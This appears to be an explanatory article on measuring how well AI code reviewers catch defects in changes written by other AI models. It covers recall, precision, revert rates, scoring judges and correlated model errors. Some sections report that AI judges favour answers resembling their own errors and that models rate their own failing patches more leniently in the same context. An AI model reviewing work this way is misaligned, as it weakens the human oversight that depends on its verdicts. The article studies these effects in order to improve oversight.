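# Validating an AI model that grades another model's code changes: labelled defects and the measurement of recall

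## How an AI code reviewer works and how its errors are counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Reviewers look mainly for defects, which are mistakes that will make the program fail or do the wrong thing. Author and reviewer were both people for most of the history of software, but at some companies an AI model (the author model) now writes most of the changes. A second AI model, or a group of AI agents working together, then reads each change and reports what is wrong with it (the reviewer model). Validating a reviewer model means measuring how often its verdicts are right and, above all, its recall, which is the share of the defects in the changes it reviews that it catches.

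### Pull requests, diffs and merges

Programmers keep a codebase in a version control system, usually git, which stores every past version of the files. To change the program, a programmer edits a separate copy and then proposes the edits as a pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, defines a pull request as a series of commits (saved steps of work), a diff, and descriptive data such as the title and author. The diff is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, with removed and added lines marked. A reviewer reads the pull request and the codebase as it was before the change, then returns comments, ideally each with a proposed fix. The earlier code matters because a line that looks harmless in the diff may break something in a file the diff does not show.

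*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a loop. The reviewer comments, the author revises, automated tests run again, and the change returns to the reviewer until it is acceptable. The team then merges the edits into the main branch, the version of the code that everyone else builds on. If a merged change turns out to be bad, the team can revert it, or undo the merge.

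Code review moves only as fast as reviewers can read, and they now have far more code to read. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts lines that reached production. Its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code.

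The number of changes has grown too. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that about 2,500 changes landed per day in May 2026 in Anthropic's monorepo, the single repository that most of the company shares, and more than 30,000 per day in September. At ten minutes per change, reading September's changes would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 625 people working eight-hour days.

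Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). The team wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author.

### One change on its way through the reviewer

Suppose an author model edits the file that manages logins so that the program renews a user's access token in the background. The change is invented, but its two defects are the sample findings in *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the reviewer it sells. Anthropic modelled that reviewer on the one it uses itself.

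On the Claude Code team, checking starts before a pull request is opened. Claude runs the tests and the build, and another agent reads the diff in a fresh context, without the session that produced the code. Once the pull request opens, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each searching for a different class of problem. For example, one might find that token renewal can race with a logout, leaving the session active after the user has left. Another might find that a function returns zero, with no error, when it receives a malformed expiry date. A third might report that a variable could be empty when it never is.

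All three are still only candidates, and a verification step now checks each one against what the code actually does. On the Claude Code team, a separate set of agents votes on each candidate. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade site's summary of the team's account, a candidate becomes a comment only if enough agents agree, and the system drops remarks that concern style alone. The warning about the empty variable fails this check. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining candidates by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. It tags the race "Important", for a bug to fix before merging, and the silent zero "Nit", for a minor one. Another tag, "Pre-existing", marks bugs that were in the code before this change.

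The effect of a finding depends on the installation. The commercial product never approves or blocks a merge by itself. Within the Claude Code team, according to @IT, every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason. A separate classifier sorts changes by risk, and low-risk changes that pass the automated checks need no human approval. If the reviewer misses a defect in one of these changes, nobody else reads the code before the merge.

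If no candidate survives, the commercial product reports that it detected no issues in the change. The change may be sound, or it may contain a defect that no searching agent noticed, or one that an agent noticed and the voters wrongly rejected. The customer may also have instructed the reviewer to skip that file. Anthropic also offers effort settings for reviews that engineers run on their own machines, and the lower settings return fewer findings with higher confidence. A recall figure therefore applies only to the configuration it was measured on (model, instructions, voting rule and effort), and can't be carried over to another configuration just because the model has the same name.

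Some changes never get a completed review because the run crashes or times out, or because the customer has reached its monthly spending cap. In these cases the product posts no findings and does not block the merge, so the change could be wrongly counted as "passed".

### The four outcomes

Suppose a team's author model proposes 125 changes in a week, and the reviewer model reads 100 of them. Suppose also that someone knows for certain which of the 100 contain a defect, though in ordinary work no one ever does. For now, assume that whenever the reviewer flags a defective change, it does so for the right reason.

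| | Change contains a defect | Change contains no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a finding | 12 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 18 |
| Reviewer reports nothing | 8 (false negatives) | 74 (true negatives) | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the basic measures come from these cells, except coverage, which also needs the 25 changes that the reviewer never read.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
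|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all changes that the reviewer read | 100 / 125 = 80% |
| Flag rate | Share of reviewed changes with at least one finding | 18 / 100 = 18% |
| Prevalence | Share of reviewed changes that contain a defect | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged changes that do contain a defect | 12 / 18 = 67% |
| Recall | Share of defective changes that the reviewer catches | 12 / 20 = 60% |
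| Specificity | Share of sound changes that the reviewer passes | 74 / 80 = 92.5% |

Precision and recall are easy to confuse because both have the 12 true positives as their numerator. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are real defects, so when it is low, engineers waste time on false alarms. Recall is the share of all the defects present that the reviewer flagged, and low recall means that defects get through. The 8 false negatives become escaped defects once the code containing them is merged.

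Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for either. Here it is 86%, but a reviewer that passed every change would still be 80% accurate, even though its recall would be zero.

The measures are tied together by a little arithmetic:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With the numbers above, the reviewer flags 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.075 × 0.80 = 0.18 of all changes. The first product is the share correctly flagged and the second is the share wrongly flagged. Precision is the first product divided by the total, so it changes with prevalence even when the reviewer stays the same. The author model might improve until only 5% of changes are defective, while recall stays at 60% and specificity at 92.5%. In every 1,000 changes, the reviewer would then catch 30 of the 50 defective ones and wrongly flag about 71 of the 950 sound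 ones, and precision would drop from 67% to about 30%. Recall does not depend on prevalence in this way, though it can still shift if the remaining defects are harder to catch.

Coverage limits how many bad changes even a good reviewer can catch. If the 25 unread changes are as defective as the rest, they include 5 more bad ones, and the team has caught 12 of 25 bad changes in total. Its recall over everything it merged is 48%, which is 80% coverage times 60% recall. Anyone who quotes the 60% should say that it applies only to reviewed changes.

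Ordinary use of a reviewer gives only the two row totals, 18 and 82. Engineers who read the findings can split the 18 into right and wrong. Splitting the 82 takes separate work that isn't needed to ship the code, but recall can't be computed without knowing that 8 of them are misses.

### Counting by change and counting by defect

Real reviewers sometimes flag a bad change for the wrong reason. For example, a reviewer may comment on a confusing variable name but miss the actual defect three lines below. The change still counts toward the flag rate, even though the reviewer didn't find the defect. Pereira and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer. By their scoring, 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it identified only 8.1% of the known defects. For a change to count as a true positive, therefore, at least one finding has to identify the defect.

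When a change contains several defects, recall depends on whether we count changes or defects. Suppose every change in a test contains five defects and the reviewer finds one in each. Recall is 100% if finding any defect in a change counts as a success, but 20% if each defect is counted separately.

Suppose the 20 defective changes in the table above contain 40 defects, 30 in the 12 changes that the reviewer caught and 10 in the 8 that it missed. If the reviewer found 14 of the 30, its recall is still 60% by change but only 35% by defect (14 out of 40). Recall by change can also be the lower of the two. A reviewer that finds all five defects in one large change but misses the only defect in each of four small ones has a recall of 20% by change and 56% by defect.

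Changes with several problems are common enough for this to matter. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, gives an average of 7.5 reported issues for pull requests of more than 1,000 lines. @IT reports that a reviewer found problems a few at a time in one of the Claude Code team's internal pull requests, which went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first round. Counting by change would score the reviewer as successful from its first finding, even though its early passes missed many of the defects it found later.

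Whether to count recall by change or by defect depends on what happens after the review. If any finding stops the merge and a person then reads the whole change carefully, catching one defect may be enough, and recall can be counted by change. If the author model fixes only what the reviewer lists and then merges, the defects it missed are merged too, so counting by defect gives the more accurate picture.

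Researchers use both methods. Pereira and colleagues count by change. They have little choice, because each of their test cases has one labelled defect (one whose presence they established independently of the reviewers they tested) and may contain others that nobody has labelled. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models as code reviewers, counts by defect. Its recall is the share of annotated issues that a model finds, and its precision is the share of the model's findings that match a real issue. It also reports a weighted F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), with weights of 4 for critical issues, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. Applying the same weights to recall can change the result a lot. If the five defects are one critical and four low, a reviewer that finds only the critical one has a weighted recall of 67%, and one that finds only a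 low one has 8%.

Specificity can be calculated only when results are counted by change, because it requires true negatives. A defect-free change that the reviewer passes is a true negative, but there is no sensible way to count the defects a change does not contain. A validation that reports recall by defect therefore still needs a set of defect-free changes, each scored as a whole, to measure false alarms through specificity.

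### The reviewer model and the scoring judge

Either count requires someone to decide whether a finding matches a labelled defect. The label might be "users remain signed in after logging out" and the reviewer's comment "token refresh races with logout". A programmer would probably match these, though they have almost no words in common. Matching is tedious on a large test, so researchers often give the work to another AI model, the scoring judge. Pereira and colleagues used three judges from different developers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and had each score the same fixed set of review comments.

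The scoring judge is separate from the voting agents inside Anthropic's pipeline, though the two are easily confused because both assess findings. The voting agents are part of the reviewer model. They work on live changes without labelled defects to check against, and if they reject a correct finding, the reviewer's recall falls. A scoring judge works only during an evaluation, where it has the labelled defect to check against, and its mistakes change the reported recall but not the reviewer's actual performance. If the judge in the example wrongly credited the reviewer with 3 of its 8 misses and accepted all 12 real catches, the reported recall would be 75% instead of 60%.

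Either the reviewer or the judge may be an unvalidated model, and validating one does not validate the other. If a team replaces its reviewer, measured recall may rise only because the judge more readily accepts the way the new model phrases its comments.

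## What coverage, comment and acceptance rates show

A team can collect many figures on an AI reviewer in daily use without labelling any defects. When Anthropic launched its commercial reviewer in March 2026, it reported that the internal version ran on nearly every pull request at the company, and that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

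A reviewer that misses most defects could produce all of these rates, provided that the changes contain enough defects. The rates may still be positive signs. ITPro's trade press report *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* described them that way, under the question "Does it work?"

### The missing quantity

In the earlier formula for the flag rate, recall times prevalence is the share of reviewed changes that the reviewer rightly flags. That share is also the flag rate times precision, so dividing by prevalence gives

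recall = flag rate × precision / prevalence

Logs give the flag rate, and engineers can measure precision by checking the flagged changes. Prevalence is unknown because nobody has looked for defects in the changes the reviewer passed.

Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,000 changes and flags 1,000, and engineers confirm that 900 of the flags are right. Coverage is 100%, the flag rate is 10% and precision is 90%. Each of the following is compatible with those figures.

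| Defective changes | Prevalence | Missed by the reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 90% |
| 4,500 | 45% | 3,600 | 20% |
| 9,900 | 99% | 9,000 | 9.1% |

The first row is the best case, in which all 9,000 passed changes are sound. In the last row all 9,000 are defective. The data alone therefore place recall between about 9% and 100%. In general the floor is

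flag rate × precision / (flag rate × precision + 1 − flag rate)

The share of defective changes is surely below 99%, and an engineer who knows the codebase can use judgement to narrow the range. If they are confident that prevalence is between 10% and 30%, they can conclude that recall is between 30% and 90%. But this narrower range depends entirely on their belief about prevalence, which the reviewer's own figures don't test.

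A high flag rate can raise the minimum possible recall. If Anthropic's reviewer flags 54% of changes and is right about 99% of them, its recall by change is at least about 54%, provided that each correctly flagged change has a finding that identifies a defect the change introduced, and not just a nit or a pre-existing bug. If only one flagged change in three has a finding about a serious new defect, the reviewer has caught such defects in 18% of changes. It could have missed serious defects in all of the other 82%, so its recall by change could be as low as 18%. Counting by defect removes even this minimum, because a change can contain any number of unreported defects.

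In many medical screening trials, only people with a positive result go on to the definitive test. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that such a trial can't yield a test's absolute sensitivity (sensitivity is the medical term for recall). It can yield the ratio of two tests' sensitivities if the disease is equally common in the groups given each test. Similarly, a team could randomly assign 5,000 code changes to each of two reviewers and confirm 450 catches by one and 300 by the other. The first reviewer then has about 1.5 times the recall of the second, but these counts don't determine whether the recalls are 90% and 60% or 15% and 10%.

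### Coverage as a ceiling

Coverage caps the recall of the whole process. The earlier calculation, coverage times recall on reviewed changes, holds only when defects are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes. Otherwise, recall on reviewed changes must be multiplied by the share of *defective* changes that the reviewer read.

The share of defective changes that the reviewer reads can differ a good deal from coverage, since changes rarely escape review at random. OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, runs an automated reviewer on one of its own repositories. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) reports that 90% of pull requests there go through it in some form. The rest are usually small, with a median of 34 lines, and do maintenance work such as updating dependencies. Suppose that a reviewer reads 900 of 1,000 changes and that 180 of those 900 are defective.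 If only 5 of the 100 unread changes are defective, the recall of the whole process can be at most 180 out of 185, or 97%. If another team's reviewer times out on very large changes, 60 of the 100 unread changes might be defective, which would lower the ceiling to 75% at the same coverage.

Anthropic's reviewer covers nearly every change, which puts the ceiling on its recall close to 100%. That is an achievement at Anthropic's volume of changes, and it means few defects are missed because a change went unreviewed. But coverage doesn't show how far below that ceiling the reviewer's recall is.

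### What moves the comment rate

The rise from 16% to 54% is the most quoted of Anthropic's figures and the hardest to interpret. ITPro took the 16% to be comments by human reviewers, which would make this a comparison of people with a machine. But in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says the share grew as the company gained confidence in the findings, after requiring its agents to write a proof that each one is valid. If so, at least part of the rise came from a change in the AI reviewer's procedure.

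Recall by change would have risen by a factor of 3.4 if prevalence and precision had stayed the same, but there is little reason to think they did. Anthropic's code output per engineer grew by 200% in the year before the launch, and engineers who produce three times as much code with an AI model's help are probably proposing different kinds of changes than before.

The flag rate also depends on the size of the changes. The reviewer reported findings on 84% of very large changes and 31% of very small ones, so a team's flag rate will rise if its changes get larger, even if the reviewer stays the same. The gap doesn't show that the reviewer is better at large changes, because a longer change has more room for defects.

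Anthropic's averages suggest that the reviewer reports fewer issues per line in large changes than in small ones. It reported 7.5 issues per change of more than 1,000 lines, which is under 7.5 per 1,000 lines, and 0.5 per change of fewer than 50 lines, which is over 10 per 1,000. Large changes may contain long stretches of routine code with few defects, or the reviewer may miss more when it has more to read. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the defects actually present.

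Comment rates also depend on what a reviewer's developers want from it. Cat Wu of Anthropic told O'Reilly, the technical publisher, that Anthropic had decided to aim for high recall because engineers needed to be able to trust the review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request at the company and comments on 36% of those that Codex, its coding agent, wrote entirely. The difference between Anthropic's 54% and OpenAI's 36% may reflect those aims, but it could equally reflect how many defects the two companies' changes contain, or what each company counts as a comment.

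### Findings that nobody marked incorrect

The identity also needs precision. The "less than 1%" figure counts complaints, so it doesn't establish a precision of over 99%. In the commercial product, Anthropic attaches optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment and asks engineers to use the second if the finding was "wrong or noisy".

Suppose the reviewer posts 1,000 findings and engineers mark 8 (0.8%) as incorrect. If they considered all 1,000 carefully, precision by finding is 99.2%. If they judged only 50, they rejected 16% of those. Anthropic's launch announcement gives the share marked incorrect but not the number of findings that engineers assessed.

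An engineer may have good reason not to mark a wrong finding as wrong. If the reviewer warns that a variable could be empty, adding a needless check takes less time than proving that it never is. On the Claude Code team, an open finding also blocks the merge, which gives the engineer another reason to accept it. Author models accept wrong findings more readily than people do. @IT reports the team's observation that agents act on every small remark, so each remark adds another round of review. If an author model accepts every finding, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the findings are correct.

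For its own measurements, the team goes beyond counting complaints and sorts the reviewer's comments by how people on the pull request responded: they fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, explained that the behaviour was intentional, or decided that it didn't matter. This separates false findings from true but trivial ones, although the sorting still relies on decisions made by people who wanted to merge the change.

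According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), industrial studies mainly evaluate AI reviewers by how developers responded to their comments. Most companies report the share of comments that led to a change. AutoCommenter, a Google system that checks code against the company's written best practices, has an estimated resolution rate near 40%. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

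OpenAI's two figures show that such rates are only loosely related to precision. Suppose 40% of the pull requests written by Codex were defective. With the 36% comment rate, recall is 41% if precision is taken to be 46%, the share of comments on those pull requests that led to a change, and 72% if precision is taken to be 80%. Neither rate is a valid substitute for precision, because both count comments and the identity needs the share of flagged *changes* that are defective. Acceptance can overestimate precision, but it can also underestimate it, because an author may ignore a correct finding.

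A problem recorded as fixed may not have been fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who points out that a function accepts −3 as a quantity. The author reformats the file, and the platform marks the comment as outdated because its line has changed, but the function still accepts −3. Alenezi tested a rule that treats any such comment as resolved, using 441 concerns in artificial revision histories of small Python programs. In 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there, the rule classed it as resolved. The histories were built to include such cases, so the same percentage should not be expected on a real platform, but edits that change a line without fixing the problem are ordinary. Anthropic's product doesn't rely only on changed lines. In repositories where it reviews every push, the reviewer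 closes the thread itself when it finds the issue fixed, so it is judging the repair of a problem that it reported. The dashboard counts these closures as feedback.

OpenHands also computes a "recall" from acceptance. Wang and Smith had an AI model list the suggestions on each pull request and note which ones the final code incorporated. They define the AI reviewer's recall as its share of all the incorporated suggestions, the rest of which came from human reviewers. They note that this measure is zero-sum, so the AI reviewer's score can rise only if the humans' score falls.

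Recall is sometimes calculated as the AI reviewer's share of the defects that either it or people found. This is a reasonable way to measure who contributes to a review, but it leaves out every defect that both missed. If a set of changes contains 100 defects, and the AI finds 20 and people find 10 others, its recall is 67% of the defects found but only 20% of all defects. If people stopped reading carefully and found none, the 67% would rise to 100%.

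### Reverts and incidents

Defects that get past every check sometimes show up after the merge. Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code's codebase more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth. These figures cover one product's repository, whereas the March figures cover all of Anthropic, so the two can't be combined.

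A defect appears in the revert count only if an author introduces it, every check before the merge misses it, it causes visible trouble, someone traces the trouble to the right change, and the team undoes that change instead of repairing it. The share of changes reverted is roughly the product of the probabilities of these steps. In the invented cases below, every change eventually merges, and anything a check catches is repaired first.

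| Case | Defective changes | Caught before merge | Escapes that surface | Surfaced escapes reverted | Reverted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Checks improve | 20% | 76% | 25% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Author model improves | 12% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Fewer escapes surface | 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Team reverts less often | 20% | 60% | 25% | 30% | 0.6% |
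| Author improves, checks get worse | 8% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 0.6% |

All five later cases show the same 40% fall. In the last one, the share of defective changes caught before the merge fell from 60% to 40%, but the revert rate still improved.

Several of these steps may well have changed on the Claude Code team. The team puts new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Employees use the feature first, and the team then releases it to the public in stages. Engineers can respond to a defect by turning off the flag or by merging a correction ("fixing forward"), and neither is a revert. But the team also invested in making mistakes quick to undo, which should make reverts more common. The mix of changes also matters, because twice as many merges may include many more small, low-risk ones.

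Not every revert removes a defect. *ReDef* (2025), a dataset of defective code changes, started with 6,257 candidate changes that developers had later reverted. It kept 3,164 and discarded most of the others because the reason for the revert wasn't clear enough.

Reverts are also rare. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, 0.17% of those by Aider, another coding agent, and 1.6% of those by people. At a rate of 1.1%, a team that merges 1,000 changes a month will see about 11 reverts, and a month with only 6 or 7 may be due to chance.

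Incident counts have a higher threshold still, because someone has to notice a failure and consider it serious enough to record. A missing permission check may sit in the code for years before an attacker finds it. Cancer screening programmes face the same delay with "interval cancers", which produce symptoms between a negative test and the next screening round. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, note that these cancers may be detected only several years after the test that missed them. A fair comparison of code changes from June and September therefore gives both months' changes the same time to fail.

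Defects that escape review and later surface in production set an upper limit on recall. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a training page, advises teams to compare the defects caught before the merge with those that escaped to production. Suppose that a process has caught 900 defective changes and that another 100 have since failed in production. There were then at least 1,000 defective changes, so recall is at most 90%, and a team that reports 90% as its recall is reporting the best case. Each further escape that surfaces lowers this limit, and counting those that stay hidden would lower it further. Some European screening programmes calculate the same ratio from detected and interval cancers, and Lei and colleagues warn that such measures can mislead when they rest on routinely collected data.

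### How much a falling revert rate proves

A defender of the Claude Code team could object that the defects that harm users are the ones that cause failures, whatever fraction of all defects they make up. The team more than doubled its output and had machines do most of the reading, yet its changes needed reverting less often. If the reviewer were missing many serious defects, some should have shown up.

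The reply has force, partly because a large fall in the reverted share isn't automatic. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7%. Such a fall is therefore evidence that the team's process as a whole is working. Other companies report similar improvements. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer merged changes at OpenAI that later needed bug fixes. Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%.

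Wang describes revert and incident rates as a guardrail, because if they rise, the team has only moved human time from reviewing code to repairing it. The evidence supports little more than this use. A falling rate makes it less likely that the new process lets through many more of the defects that fail quickly and visibly, but it is much weaker evidence about defects that go unnoticed, such as security holes and slow data corruption. The tests, the security review, the human approvals and any improvement in the author model also affect the rate, so a fall does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

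A team could measure the effect of the reviewer's comments by withholding them on a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing later revert rates. Both groups would have the same author model, tests and release process, so a difference larger than chance could be attributed to the comments. At revert rates near 1%, the samples would have to be large. With 10,000 changes in each group, the team might revert 100 of those merged without comments and 60 of those merged with them, which would mean the comments had prevented about 40 reverts. The reviewer's recall would still be unknown, because neither count includes defects that never surfaced. To find those, someone has to examine changes that the reviewer passed, which is the subject of "Estimating recall on live changes by auditing what passed".

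## What agreement between two models shows

People need a lot of time to check the changes a reviewer passed, so a team may prefer to ask another model to do it. If the second model also finds nothing, or if several reviewing agents agree, the team may conclude that the first reviewer missed few defects. Anthropic's reviewer already relies partly on agreement, since some of its agents vote on what others report. The software developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that all of these agents are Claude: "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it."

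The agreement rate alone proves almost nothing. Two reviewers that passed every change would agree 100% of the time.

### What a second approval adds

Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, and the first model catches 120 of them, a recall of 60%, and misses 80. A second model also has a recall of 60%. The value of its approval depends on how many of the 80 missed changes it catches.

| | Caught among the first model's 120 catches | Caught among its 80 misses | Missed by both | Combined recall |
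|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 72 | 48 | 32 | 84% |
| Misses overlap heavily | 104 | 16 | 64 | 68% |

If neither model raises false alarms, 9.1% of the changes that the first model passes are defective. Among changes that both models pass, 3.8% are defective if their misses are independent and 7.4% if the misses overlap heavily. In either case, the second approval is some evidence that a change is sound, but the team can't tell how strong that evidence is without knowing the second model's recall on the defects that the first one misses.

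*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate this for one pair of models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude (in a new session) and GPT-5.4 then reviewed all 30. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. GPT-5.4 found 63% (35 of 56) of the errors that Claude found, but only 31% (29 of 94) of those that Claude missed. The counts are approximate because Song's automatic matching could count an error as found when a comment only pointed to the right line.

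### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract any model.

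Choosing models from different companies removes only part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, pairs of models agreed 30 percentage points more than chance on average. Sharing a company added about 7 points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, reviewers will miss fewer defects as they improve, but two reviewers will have a larger share of their misses in common.

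Goel and colleagues also ran a test closer to code review, in which nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. Similarly, a reviewer that misreads a requirement in the same way as the author model would pass the resulting change.

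*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives direct evidence that models writing code share misreadings. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented one specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. AI agents from several companies wrote the new programs, in three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a screening test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the human programmers' failures in 1986 had clustered too. Letting three programs vote on each output still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

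For a panel of models that vote, a standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent votes. If *k* votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine different models, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the models were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly provides even less independent evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) asked each of seven models the same question ten times. On the more balanced half of their benchmark, the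 ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Agents with different instructions, like the ones in Anthropic's reviewer that search for different classes of problem, may be less correlated than repeated answers from one model.

Voting also has a limited role in recall, since it can remove a wrong finding but can't add a defect that no agent noticed. It can discard correct answers too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Code reviewers can check a finding against the code, so a team that cares about recall should do this for findings that only one model made before discarding them.

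### Do models go easy on their own code?

Shared errors would make a model a weak reviewer of its own code even if it judged that code impartially. Self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own output, would weaken its reviews further. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), early studies overstated this tendency because they didn't separate favouritism from quality. A model should prefer its own answers when they are better than its rival's.

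*Style, Not Self* (2026) addresses this problem by having a neutral model judge the same pairs of short programs. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek itself chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the gap came from a preference for documented code. When only one program in a pair had a docstring (a short description at the top of a function), Claude chose it 84% of the time. After the researchers normalised the style of the code, no model showed a significant preference for its own solutions.

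A model's rating of a code change may depend more on whether it reviews the change in a fresh context than on who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate their correctness, then used tests to see which patches worked. When a model rated a patch in a fresh context, it scored a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. When it wrote and rated the patch in a single response, the figure fell to 89%, mostly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

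Song's results are less clear, since Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had produced the work, and the difference was not significant. A fresh context adds little overhead, and the Claude Code team already uses one for the check before a pull request opens. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias largely disappeared when models rated code from elsewhere, so a test on a fixed set of other people's changes can overstate the recall of a model that reviews its own work in the same session.

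### Estimating missed defects from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, with two reviewers in place of the two catches. If reviewer A finds n1 defects, reviewer B finds n2 and m are the same, then

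estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The formula treats B's findings as a fair sample of all the defects. Suppose A finds 60 defects, B finds 50, and 40 defects appear in both sets. A found 40 of B's 50, so its estimated recall is 80%, and the estimated total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two reviewers found 70 different defects between them, so by this estimate 5 remain undiscovered.

Now suppose the changes contain 75 more defects that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because they depend on how the company deploys the program. The counts are still 60, 50 and 40, and the formula still gives 75, but the true total is 150 and A's true recall is 40%. The counts would also be the same if there were 750 such defects.

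The estimate also fails, less drastically, when some defects are merely harder than others for both reviewers. Let *p* be the chance that A finds a given defect and *q* the chance that B does. The formula then gives roughly

true total × average(p) × average(q) / average(p × q)

If the defects that are easy for A are also easy for B, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. That makes the reviewers' recall look too high.

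Song's experiment can test the formula because the total number of errors is known. Claude caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, with 35 caught by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 102 errors, but there were 150. It therefore overestimates recall, giving 55% for Claude instead of 37%, and 63% for GPT-5.4 instead of 43%. The same kinds of error were easy for both models to catch. On average, Claude caught 48% of factual errors and 19% of missing functions, while GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, caught 58% and 21%.

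Two reviews by the same model give a worse estimate. Claude's three fresh-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the best pair together found 64 different errors. The formula gives a total of 71 or 77, depending on which of the two smaller reviews was in that pair. Both totals are about half the true number.

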